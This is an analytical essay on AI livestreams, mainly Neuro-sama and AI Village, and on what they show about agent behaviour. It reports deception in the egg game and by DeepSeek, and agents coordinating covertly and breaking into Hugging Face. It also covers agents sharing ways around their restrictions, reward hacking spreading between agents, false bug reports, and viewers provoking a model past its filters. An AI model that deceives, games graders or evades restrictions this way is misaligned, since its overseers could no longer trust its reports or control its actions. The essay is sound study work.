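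Many fans are also attached to the character. In the survey, 70% called Neuro-sama a virtual friend and 69% an electronic daughter who needs care. Most (72%) recognized it as a technical project, but only 45% thought of it as a program to test and explore. These percentages describe devoted fans. Ye and colleagues recruited largely through fan groups and offered a chance to win a plush toy, and over half the respondents watched almost every day.

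Such an audience often likes the faults. Wei and colleagues analysed 108,000 Reddit posts and 136,000 YouTube comments and found that viewers consistently treated randomness as an endearing trait. Hu and Freeman (2026), in *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot*, found the same attitude in 1,891 comments on a fan channel's clips, where one viewer thought it "kind of cute" that Neuro-sama lagged while processing donations. Wu and Lingel studied 15 months of streams and the fans' online community, and concluded that glitches are central to the appeal. All three studies concern the same performer and mostly people who like it, but their findings agree even though they used different material.

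A laboratory that finds a fault in its model normally wants to fix it, but Vedal risks losing part of the show if he fixes Neuro-sama or its "twin sister", Evil Neuro, a second AI character he introduced in 2023. One commenter said that big changes to the characters' training might destroy their personalities "like a lobotomy". Hu and Freeman describe a loop in which people applaud replies that their own messages helped shape. Another commenter thought the characters' sense of right and wrong was "based upon what would be funny to twitch chat". A third commenter was uncomfortable when Evil Neuro kept urging a guest, who had been having mental health problems, to mix chicken with drugs.

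### What a show like this can test

A popular AI VTuber is a good test of what a model says under constant provocation. Mein-MMO's *Viewers extract terrible statements from AI streamer on Twitch* describes viewers luring Neuro-sama into controversial remarks before the suspension. AI companies pay people to attack their models in much the same way, but Twitch viewers do it unpaid and keep at it for years. An offensive reply that gets through proves that the filter can fail, even without a control group.

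A month with few offensive remarks is weaker evidence that the filter works. Viewers can count how often they hear "filtered", but they can't see what the model was going to say or how many provocations reached it. Vedal also changes the filters and can switch them off. If offensive remarks become rarer, the cause could be a better filter, stricter moderation of the chat or viewers trying less often to provoke the model.

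*Nothing, Forever* failed in a different way. The art collective Mismatch Media began streaming this animated parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld* around the clock on 14 December 2022, with dialogue from an OpenAI model. On 6 February 2023 Twitch suspended it for 14 days after its comedian character made transphobic remarks in a stand-up routine. Mismatch Media said that an outage had forced it to switch to a less capable OpenAI model, and that it had wrongly believed OpenAI's moderation system was checking the text.

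The show had run for about 1,300 hours by then, but most of those hours gave no indication of how it would behave after the switch. The ban also provides little evidence about the original model. It is good evidence that a harness can fail when its operator replaces one part in a hurry, and that nobody may notice a missing filter until something offensive is broadcast live.

Streams are also useful for studying attachment, because fans display it in public. Wu and Lingel describe how Neuro-sama asked whether Vedal loved it and viewers urged him in the chat to "say it back". In Hu and Freeman's sample, about 9% of comments raised the risk of emotional harm. One viewer complained that the audience stays sad after the AI has cheerfully changed the subject. This evidence is about people, and it would be hard to collect from private conversations with a chatbot.

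A VTuber stream can't show what its model would do unprompted. Vedal designed Neuro-sama's character, viewers supply most of the topics, and a strange reply that gets a laugh is more likely to remain after the next update. When Neuro-sama talks about taking over the world with a swarm of drones, a viewer can't tell whether the idea reflects a tendency of the underlying model or is a joke that worked. Fans liked that one so much that they named themselves the Swarm. Only Vedal has the means to separate the two, by running the same model without the character's instructions or a live chat and comparing it with a copy trained before the joke caught on.

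### How the Village stays watchable

The Village doesn't depend on viewers' payments, but AI Digest runs it partly to inform the public, so it needs people to keep watching. In October 2025 the operators gave the agents a week to choose their own goals. In the message shown on AI Digest's page for that week, they asked the agents not to track or report supposed bugs, and to begin each day by stating their goals "to help viewers follow along". According to the machine-written summary, spreadsheets were also off limits.

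These instructions made sense, because the supposed bugs were the agents' own mistakes and some agents had spent weeks on spreadsheets. But the instructions also made the week a poor test of what agents do when they are free to choose, since they excluded two things that several agents had repeatedly chosen. According to AI Digest's summary, the agents made generative art, news digests and bots that used NASA data, but still struggled with imaginary bugs.

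In May 2026 the operators gave the agents the task of entertaining people. Each agent had to run a YouTube channel for human viewers, with between one and ten videos, and put quality ahead of quantity. According to AI Digest's summary, several agents read "1-10" as ten, and Claude Opus 4.5 quickly made ten philosophical videos. An audience can reasonably judge this task, but the task is also more fun to follow than reconciling a year of invoices, which is closer to the work that many companies want agents to do. If the operators avoid dull goals, even a long run of the Village will provide little evidence about how agents handle dull work.

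Removing a weak agent also makes the group on screen look more capable. The operators retired o3, which kept derailing the other agents. Tekofsky reports that they also retired Grok 4 because it couldn't work out how to use the Village's tools. In the week when each agent had to build a website, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ended up building Grok 4's. The operators didn't retire either agent for being boring, and a retired agent can come back with its memory intact.

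Gemini 2.5 Pro also led other agents astray, yet it was still in the Village in the summer of 2026. It has given the blog some of its best stories. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists a post on Gemini's "drama and dysfunction", one on its rescue and a guest post that treats it as a case study in misalignment. The operators may have kept it because a long breakdown is worth studying, or because they had stopped retiring agents. But an operator who only wanted an audience would have kept it too, so we can't tell from the decision which motive mattered.

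### Product launches and advertisements

Companies want a stream to make their product look capable, so they tend to highlight successes. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it posted that Claude had beaten Brock, the first gym leader in *Pokémon Red*, "within hours" and Misty, the second, "days later". Futurism, which quotes the post, reported that the new model had three badges and that the older Claude 3.5 had stalled in the starting area.

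The post was accurate as far as anyone can tell, but it left out what those days were like. According to a later account, Claude was stuck for about 80 hours in Mt. Moon, the cave between Brock's gym and Misty's. That is a little over three days, so "days later" would fit that delay. Anthropic deserves some credit for opening the stream the same week, because viewers could watch Claude get lost. For Claude Fable 5's victory in *FireRed* in 2026, Anthropic released only a 52-second time-lapse.

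Some streams are advertisements from the outset. Mathiesen's *Jev Plays Pokémon Red* shows an AI decision model called Jev playing the game live, with the odds it gives each option. Below the feed, the game's Professor Oak explains that Jev only knew where to go because it had a guide, and that "your users need one too". The guide for sale is an assistant from Frigade, Mathiesen's employer.

This advertisement is more open than many research projects. It discloses that the agent had help, which is the point of the sales pitch, and links to the source code, whereas the Village's harness code is not public. Anyone with the game could in principle repeat the run and see how often Jev gets stuck. The commercial motive matters more when outsiders can't repeat a run, because a company has little reason to broadcast its failed attempts.

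### One strange hour in a hundred

Most people see a stream through clips. Ye and colleagues surveyed fans of Neuro-sama and found that 96% had discovered her through videos a platform recommended. Even among the 12 dedicated fans they interviewed, eight mainly watched clips.

Suppose an agent does something strange in 1 hour out of 100. If every clip comes from that hour, someone who watches only clips sees only strange behaviour and may overestimate how common it is by a factor of 100. Watching more clips won't help, because they would look the same whether strange hours were 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

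Real editors also include a few ordinary moments. If *s* is the true share of strange hours, and an editor is *k* times as likely to take a clip from a strange hour as from an ordinary one, the share of clips that are strange is

*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*).

With *s* at 1% and *k* at 50, this comes to about 34%. A viewer who knew *k* could work backwards to the true 1%, but editors don't publish *k* and probably couldn't estimate it.

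Clips can also hide progress. In the summer of 2026 the Village had 27 agents running for eight hours each weekday, or 4,320 agent-hours in four weeks. If agents did something strange in 1 of every 100 agent-hours, there would be about 43 strange hours in that time. If better models cut the rate to 1 in 1,000, there would still be about four, enough for a monthly post with three good stories. The agents would be ten times more reliable, but the post would look just as odd. AI Digest publishes such a post, and promised "the best threads of the month" in the one for July 2026.

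Launch posts lead viewers to make the opposite mistake. If a company shows only the hours in which its agent makes progress, viewers will overestimate how reliable the agent is. The same formula applies, with "successful" in place of "strange". Someone who sees both kinds of clip may conclude that agents alternate between impressive work and bizarre behavior, when they spend most of their time clicking through forms.

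Selection may also affect the academic research. More than 90% of the fans surveyed thought Neuro-sama was less predictable than human VTubers. They may be right, but about half had not regularly watched human VTubers before, and many probably knew Neuro-sama largely from its oddest moments. Hu and Freeman took all the comments they studied from a channel of fan-chosen clips. They acknowledge that this favours engaged viewers, but the comments are also mostly about scenes that somebody thought worth saving.

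### Whether anyone checks the full record

Operators can reply that selecting highlights does little harm when the whole record is public. The Village publishes replays, chat logs and agents' reasoning, so anyone who doubts a highlight can check the hours around it. Willison did this after the email to Rob Pike and found an explanation within a day.

The difficulty is how much there is to read. In late 2025, the Village's 11 agents ran four hours a day, producing 44 agent-hours daily. By the following summer, the total was 216 a day. Watching all of that at normal speed would take 27 people working full-time, and reading the text ten times faster would still take almost three people. AI Digest doesn't say how many people open the logs, but few outsiders seem to have published their own reading of them, and even the operators can't keep up. The agents' false emails to charities and journalists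 entered the public record as the agents wrote them, yet the best-known account came from the operators.

People who do open the logs usually follow a link from a highlights post or search for an incident they have heard about, so they read the logs from the same strange hour as everyone else. Willison's investigation established what had happened to Pike, but it wasn't designed to show how often agents do such things.

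Checking a stream for strange hours doesn't require many readers if they choose the hours at random. Suppose someone reads 300 randomly selected agent-hours from the four-week total of 4,320. If 1% of the hours are strange, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. At ten times normal speed, reading them takes 30 hours. The method works even though neighbouring hours of a stream resemble each other, because the reader picks each hour separately. The reader could use the sample to estimate how common strange hours were in the Village that month, but not to predict what another copy of the same agent would do.

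Public logs therefore make it easy to correct for misleading clips, but they can't show what agents would have done with goals that operators never set, or how retired agents would have behaved later. The recordings of Neuro-sama could support a similar count. Ye and colleagues downloaded more than 20 hours of complete streams, but they classified what viewers wrote, so the share of Neuro-sama's replies that are strange is still unknown. A 52-second launch video doesn't provide enough material for such a count.

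## Whether behaviour seen on streams predicts behaviour elsewhere

Someone who samples the Village's logs at random can estimate how often its agents misbehave, but most people will deal with other agents in other places. An unrelated incident in July 2026 gave the Village's operators a chance to check whether their observations apply elsewhere. While OpenAI was testing its agents on cybersecurity tasks, many of them coordinated through an unintended channel and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models.

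Soon after OpenAI published its report on 26 August, AI Village's operators went through it point by point and argued that much of what had surprised people had been visible in the Village for quite a while. No other stream's operators have made such a specific claim about agents elsewhere.

### Two very different groups of agents

The Village had 27 agents, each running on a different model. Each had its own computer, internet access, a shared chat and months of notes. OpenAI ran about 1,200 copies of two models, mostly alone, with no internet access and no approved way to talk to one another. Both groups had goals ranging from challenging to impossible. The Village's agents always had cybersecurity safeguards and a help-desk address, whereas OpenAI's had safeguards only some of the time and no way to contact the researchers. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*,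 adds that OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring and used models less inclined to refuse hacking tasks.

Group size matters even if the individual agents are alike. Suppose one agent in 200 would set up a secret message board when it got stuck. The chance that a group of *n* agents includes at least one such agent is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or about 13% for 27 agents and 99.8% for 1,200. One is enough, because the others only have to find the board and join in. The Village's agents run for much longer, so each has more opportunities, but behaviour that is almost certain to occur in a large group can still be absent from a small one.

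Anderson warns that when one copy of a model goes wrong because of its situation, other copies in the same situation are likely to do the same. The Village has only one copy of each model, so it can't show a thousand agents making the same bad decision at once.

### Matches, misses and gaps

The table sorts the main comparisons by how well the Village's record fits OpenAI's report.

| What OpenAI's agents did | What the Village's operators had seen | Result |
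|---|---|---|
| Organised around a leader | Some agents appoint themselves leader | Match |
| Formed teams with their own goals | GPT agents ran an infrastructure team during a leadership election | Match |
| Divided up the work | Agents often do this, even in competitions | Match |
| Reasoned about how to game the grader | Many agents considered ways to adjust a score | Match |
| Followed dubious instructions from other agents | Agents often do this, but unpredictably | Match |
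| Got in one another's way | Agents regularly interfere with each other's code | Match |
| Broke the rules on impossible tasks | No desperate strategies | Miss |
| Abandoned their own tasks to serve the group | Agents drifted towards their own projects | Miss |
| Cooperated covertly through notes | Agents cooperate openly, so nothing covert to detect | Not testable |
| Changed priorities under time pressure | Odd behaviour around clocks, but no study | Not tested |
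| Feared a trick and didn't alert humans | Agents always have a help desk | Not testable |

Some of the matches are too general to have warned anyone. People who edit the same code also get in one another's way, so it is unsurprising that a thousand agents did too. The Village's record also contains opposite behaviours, so the operators could have found a match even if OpenAI had reported that its agents usually rejected bad instructions. When the agents had to fine-tune a model to be their leader, GPT-5.5 wrote an inadequate specification and Claude Opus 4.7 instantly agreed to it, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused when DeepSeek-V3.2 tried to impose a made-up performance measure on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

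The match on leadership is weaker when it comes to which models lead. DeepSeek-V3.2 is the bossiest agent in the Village, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, is the least bossy. Someone predicting the behaviour of OpenAI's agents from that ranking might have expected no leader to emerge.

AI Village also compares the OpenAI agents' attack on an outside company to Sonnet 4.6's refusal to play the saboteur in the egg game. In both cases, agents with conflicting goals resolved the conflict in a way nobody intended. But the parallel is very abstract, since Sonnet only declined to deceive its teammates.

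The misses concern what made the incident dangerous. The operators had asked their agents to reduce global poverty and global suffering, and none of them went out of bounds while trying. The operators think this is because Village agents get no reward for success and probably know it, so failure doesn't make them desperate. They cite Gemini 2.5 Pro in support, because it struggles with every task and did fall into despair. But Gemini doesn't get a reward either, so its despair is at least as much evidence against the explanation as for it.

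A simpler explanation is that work on global poverty has no correct answer to check against, so an agent can build a website, email some charities and report that as progress. When an agent is given an unsolvable puzzle and an automatic checker, it can pass only by cheating. The operators could test this explanation by giving the Village such a puzzle.

The other miss may not be real, because AI Village says that further inspection of the data may turn up agents serving the group at the expense of their goals.

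### What a prediction in advance would have looked like

AI Village's operators concede that "hindsight is 20/20" and that they chose observations to fit the incident. They also say they were substantially less surprised than most people. That may well be true, but they don't cite any forecast they made beforehand.

Some of the evidence may also be too recent to have predicted the incident. The agents reasoned about adjusting scores during a goal that ran over the summer of 2026, and the GPT-5.6 agents set their own limits on contacting people that same summer, so both may overlap with the incident or follow it. The example of the fine-tuned leader is earlier, because AI Village published its account of the goal with that leader on 8 July, eight days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

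The closest thing to an advance warning from the Village came from two outside observers, Kozobarich and Horwitz. In February 2026 they wrote that "paranoid worldviews are contagious" among agents, and that one model's quirk becomes a risk to the whole system once models build on each other's work. They called their notes far from rigorous, and they had watched agents spread a false belief about software bugs, not copy an attack.

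People who weren't relying on the Village came at least as close to predicting the incident. Anderson points to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), which warned that groups of agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". That warning describes the dangerous part of the incident better than any of the matches in the table.

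The best predictor of the Hugging Face break-in was probably the earlier behaviour of OpenAI's own agents. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes how agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki in mid-June, although they were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. This was nearly the same behaviour as in the break-in, about a month earlier. It would have been more useful to a forecaster than a year of watching the Village, but the researchers who found the posts reported them only after the break-in.

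A useful forecast would have named the setting, the behaviour, a deadline and a probability. For example, someone could have forecast in May 2026 a 60% chance that a leading AI company would report, by the end of the year, at least 100 supposedly separate agents sharing information about a test. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. With *o* = 1, a forecast of 60% would have scored 0.16, and a forecast of 10% would have scored 0.81.

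This method would also have counted wrong forecasts. If the operators had relied on their own record and given only a 10% chance that agents would break out of bounds on impossible tasks, they would have scored badly on the question that mattered most. One forecast is weak evidence, but with a few dozen, AI Digest could ask AI researchers who don't follow the Village the same questions and see whether watching it improves people's scores.

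### What closer study of the Village has found

AI Village has suggested questions for researchers who use its logs, including some that require counting, such as which agents over-report success the most. AI Digest also offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to people who explore the data and write up their findings. The Village team asks anyone who finds nothing interesting to send a private message, so that it can steer others away from unproductive questions. Because these messages are private, readers of the blog will still see mainly the positive results.

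The egg game, a test that the operators ran inside the Village, was too small to measure how well agents deceive. Two of the six agents that played saboteur succeeded. Even if those six were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%. Their results also weren't independent, because later saboteurs learned from earlier ones. The dice could also leave some agents untested as saboteurs, since an agent has about a 40% chance of never rolling a one over five days.

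Outside evidence does support one observation from the game, that agents deceive less when they might get caught. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.1 planned to write the team's egg-scanning tool itself to make it easier to slip an egg past the scan, but then dropped the plan because it might get caught. Sonnet 4.6's refusal had a similar motive, and Sonnet 4.5 followed its example the next day.

*Four Bridges* (2026) studies deception under more controlled conditions, without telling any agent to deceive. Four agents choose among four rooms. One room is deadly, and the others hold food that is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it. One agent knows which room is deadly and can warn the others or keep quiet. When the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew, so that silence could no longer be mistaken for ignorance, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models they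 tested. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal changed only one model's behaviour. Most of these models therefore responded more to the chance of exposure than to the harm they might do.

*Four Bridges* also found that suspicion can be harmful. Agents often challenged a warning, and those that did entered the deadly room twice as often as those that didn't. In the egg game, the agents voted out GPT-5 on equally poor grounds, but they only lost a teammate for the day.

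A guest study that AI Digest published in 2026 treats Gemini 2.5 Pro's long decline as a case of misalignment that compounds over time. According to AI Village, the study concludes that despair pushed Gemini into misaligned behaviour. Kozobarich and Horwitz give an example of how one error could lead to another. When Gemini clicked on a chat icon it had imagined on its toolbar, the calculator opened. It named this the "chat-to-calculator bug". It then imagined receiving messages through the nonexistent icon, while using the real chat to tell the other agents that it couldn't reach them.

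Corrections to Gemini didn't last, so its record in the Village has been a good guide to what it would do there next. On day 252, in December 2025, Binksmith told the agents that most of their bugs were user error. Gemini recorded this as "The Great Misinterpretation" and disowned its whole list of named failures. But it also reported "game-breaking bugs" during the chess tournament and quit. In 2026, after the other agents talked it out of believing in a hostile adversary, it went back to blaming bugs.

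Showing that despair was the cause is harder. Failed clicks could have produced both the despair and the false beliefs, and there is only one copy of Gemini to study. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a machine-written profile, describes Gemini's browser trouble as real but says that Gemini blamed its tools before checking. The logs, which *Saving Gemini* tells readers where to find, could help because they are long enough to compare what Gemini did after failed clicks when it had expressed despair with what it did when it hadn't. If false reports increased only after the despair, the guest study's conclusion would be much stronger.

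AI Digest's *Persuasion in the AI Village: DeepSeek-V3.2 & Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2026) examines how two agents win others over. AI Village calls DeepSeek-V3.2 the most misaligned model in the Village because it dupes other agents at the highest rate, at least among the cases the team could detect. Clumsy deception is the easiest kind to detect. DeepSeek's mistakes are also unusually easy to count because, according to AI Digest, its projects include a public log of its own corrections, each with a time and a link for checking it. A model that deceived more skilfully, or never admitted an error, would look better in the same data.

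### An experiment on copied cheating

In the Village, at OpenAI and at Google DeepMind, agents seem to have picked up bad habits from one another. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found a way to get false mathematical proofs past an automatic checker. The system saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. The technology site tbreak reports that the group then "solved" its last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

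Observation alone can't show how much of this is copying. One of OpenAI's agents reasoned that it should continue the attack because of "peers doing it", which suggests that other agents influenced it. But Anderson points out that an agent would probably have found the message board only if it was already looking for a way to cheat. Similar agents with the same problem could also have thought of the same trick independently.

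*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) separated these explanations in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' earlier code, usually labelled as accepted or rejected.

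Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they could copy one another. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who worked without it. Someone watching the teams on a stream might have concluded that working in a team encourages cheating, and would have had little chance of finding the actual cause, especially if the operator hadn't published the prompts.

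In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Teammates working on the same problem could have cheated for the same reasons, which might explain the gap, so Vaid also planted cheats in the record and assigned agents to see different numbers of them. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1, so exposure itself caused much of the cheating.

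Catching a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. An honest agent's warning in the team chat worked much better if it came before anyone had approved the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record. Vaid suggests this is one reason DeepMind's whistleblowers failed.

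Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far a single cheat could spread. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and nothing was labelled. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to 12% instead. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

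The experiments also help explain why behaviour in the Village failed to predict behaviour on impossible tasks elsewhere. No agent could pass Vaid's tests honestly, yet few cheated when they worked alone without the sentence about acceptance. Agents cheated far more often when they had an example to copy or a hint that cheating would be accepted. Agents working on the Village's poverty goal had neither.

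Vaid's results give less support to the idea that misbehaviour builds up through memory. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Gemini's false beliefs lasted for months in its notes, so summarising may preserve beliefs about the environment better than a willingness to cheat. Vaid used only programming problems with a faulty test, and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start or spread in other work.

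### Whether a model's reputation carries over

The Village's operators have never caught a Claude agent cheating, but this is weak evidence because the agents had only a handful of opportunities. Vaid provides much more evidence. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that would be accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 attempts. If the attempts were independent, this would rule out a cheating rate above about 3.5% in that situation. They covered only 14 problems, so the true limit is somewhat higher.

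Claude models have behaved worse in other settings. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the cheats may have been harder for GPT-5.5 to carry out. Anderson reports that copies of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. A good record in the Village is therefore evidence about particular Claude models in particular situations, but only weak evidence about the whole family.

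GPT-5.6 Luna's reputation in the Village for excessive caution predicted its behaviour elsewhere even less well. In Vaid's experiments, the model broke an explicit rule almost every time it saw a teammate get away with breaking it. Its caution about contacting strangers evidently didn't extend to rules in general.

AI Village suggests that a mixed group might resist some kinds of cheating because its agents catch different instances of it in one another. Vaid's main experiments used teams of a single model, so they can't settle this. MATS advertises a project, led by Tekofsky, in which researchers can run their own version of the Village. Its suggested experiments include comparing mixed teams with uniform ones and looking for cases where a less capable agent corrupts a better-behaved one. Researchers could put Opus 5.5 on teams with Luna and measure whether Luna cheats less or Opus cheats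 more. Vaid's results suggest that the timing of Opus's warnings would matter a great deal.

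## Whether streams should be formalized, and how

To find out whether Opus 5.5 would improve Luna's behaviour, researchers would have to run many teams under the same conditions, which the Village was not built to do. Operators could turn their streams into controlled tests like this, keep running them as they like but publish more about how each one works, or change nothing.

### The case for leaving streams alone

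Several of the best findings from streams came from operators changing their plans when something interesting happened, which a schedule fixed in advance would not have allowed. The Village's team scheduled Gemini's rescue because Gemini had gone wrong, and tested o3 with a fresh memory because viewers kept suspecting that it lied.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* describes a similar case, Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in an office. The first version lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning and excessive discounts. A later version reported a profit every week, but staff at the *Wall Street Journal* still talked it into giving everything away. A fixed list of customer requests written beforehand might easily have left out the ones that persuaded it.

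Standard conditions can also make a test less like real work. Kapoor and colleagues think standardization is one reason benchmarks don't measure the abilities people care about.

These are good reasons to let operators run streams as they please, but most of the trouble starts when someone cites a stream as evidence. The confusion over Gemini's first Pokémon run came when Kilpatrick publicised Gemini's lead over Claude. Zhang did no harm by improving his harness in the middle of the run. An operator who says that models are becoming more honest should publish enough for readers to check the claim, but an entertainer such as Vedal, who makes no claims about what his model can do, doesn't owe researchers a report.

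### What makes something an open-world evaluation

Kapoor and colleagues offer a middle course, the open-world evaluation, in which people give an agent a long, messy, realistic task a few times and judge its performance mainly by reading its logs. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* uses five dimensions to distinguish such a test from a benchmark, and classifies a test by its overall pattern instead of requiring all five.

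| Dimension | Typical open-world evaluation | Claude Plays Pokémon | AI Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Live users, services or platforms | Closed game | Open internet |
| Complexity and duration | Days or weeks of human effort, many linked steps | One long game | Goals of a week or more |
| Number of tasks | One or a few | One | One at a time, dozens in total |
| Human intervention | People may clear obstacles unrelated to the ability under test | Allowed | Allowed |
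| Method of evaluation | Close reading of logs | Reading, plus progress in the game | Mostly reading |

Kapoor and colleagues count both streams as open-world evaluations, even though Claude's game has no contact with the outside world. Anthropic's search for security holes in the Firefox browser also used agents, but its main aim was to fix the holes. Kapoor and colleagues would count such work as an evaluation only if someone systematically documented the agent's part in it. The same condition seems right for streams, because viewers can't tell from a broadcast alone which parts of the work the agent did.

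Their six recommendations are mostly about documentation:

1. State which ability the run measures and what a success would show.
2. Let people help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they did.
3. Analyse the logs and publish them.
4. Monitor the agent as it works, for instance with a second agent that flags anything odd.
5. Do dry runs first.
6. Report the cost along with the result.

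Anthropic's C compiler illustrates the first recommendation. Some people saw months of expert work finished in days, while others saw a compiler well below professional standards. Both groups were right, but they were judging different things, and Anthropic hadn't made clear which one the project was meant to test. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed earlier open-world evaluations and found that almost every one lacked a clear definition of the ability being tested, a record of human help, public logs or an account of cost and capability together.

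### An iPhone app, tested by these rules

Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to follow their own advice. They plan to run a new experiment every one to two months, according to Princeton University. The first involved the iPhone app that Apple approved after ten days.

The researchers wanted to know whether an agent could get through Apple's submission process, so they asked for only a simple app. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a Mac, an email account and developer accounts, and ran it in OpenClaw, the software that Moltbook's agents also use. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50. The researchers did two dry runs without submitting anything to Apple, and fixed the faults they found before the real attempt.

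Four of the five interventions had nothing to do with the agent's ability. Some were steps that Apple reserves for humans, such as approving the public release, and one followed a crash in OpenClaw. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the software for the crash was a judgment call. The fifth came when the agent lost track of its login details and asked for help, but then solved the problem itself by finding a stored access key.

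The outcome alone would not have revealed the made-up phone number in the logs, or how the agent saved money while it waited for Apple's decision. Without prompting, it handed the status checks to helper agents and started keeping shorter notes, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days of checking at the original rate would have cost about $8,400, whereas the whole experiment cost about $1,000.

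The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and the screenshot the agent made for the App Store has visible formatting errors, but Apple approved it. The trial therefore shows that an agent can get an app through Apple's process, which is what the researchers set out to test, but it provides little evidence about whether agents make good apps.

### Two research papers that their subjects' experts rejected

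The second trial was much harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then had the papers' authors grade what the agents wrote. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agents couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

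Anonymous review by a conference would have been a weaker test. Two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and mention only the one that a conference accepts.

One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when data in tables has changed too much for a model to handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful chips for experiments. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the first paper a 2 and the second a 1, both clear rejections. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal existed.

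Two rejections alone are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. An agent that earned an acceptance 77% of the time would have slightly more than a 5% chance of failing twice. The logs are more informative because they show how the agents failed. The first agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Neither agent used half of its budget for model use. A second copy of the model reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, yet the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, nearly all the same failures appeared, so neither Claude nor OpenClaw can fully explain them.

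This negative result is more convincing because the agents had help. The team fixed a fault in OpenClaw, gave the agents an extra day, and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly. This help is on record, so readers can see that the papers failed despite it. If the papers had succeeded, the same record would have been a reason to give the agents less credit.

Kirgis and colleagues also collected predictions in advance, which the Village's operators had not done before the Hugging Face break-in. Twelve collaborators gave a median chance of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who described likely failures expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except the fault in OpenClaw. Without the written predictions, people could easily have claimed afterwards that they had expected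 good engineering and poor judgment.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Publishing everything would let other experts check the graders' verdicts, but one of the original papers was still unpublished, so the team withheld the detailed logs for that project. Using unpublished questions makes a test fairer to grade, but it also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. The models tested are no longer the newest, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to try stronger ones, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

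### How to search logs without fooling yourself

Publishing logs is of little use if nobody can search them reliably. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method and illustrates it with a test of 40 hacking exercises that agents attempted ten times each.

The first step is to decide what the analysis is for. In the example, the researchers wanted to know whether they could trust the test's scores. The second step is to prepare the logs, which the researchers did by putting them into a searchable database and removing incomplete runs. The third step is to read some of the logs, including successes, failures and oddities such as very short runs. Scores had been unexpectedly low, and in the failed runs the researchers found agents that had declined to continue because a step was "too dangerous". Some of the failures therefore reflected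 unwillingness and were weak evidence about skill.

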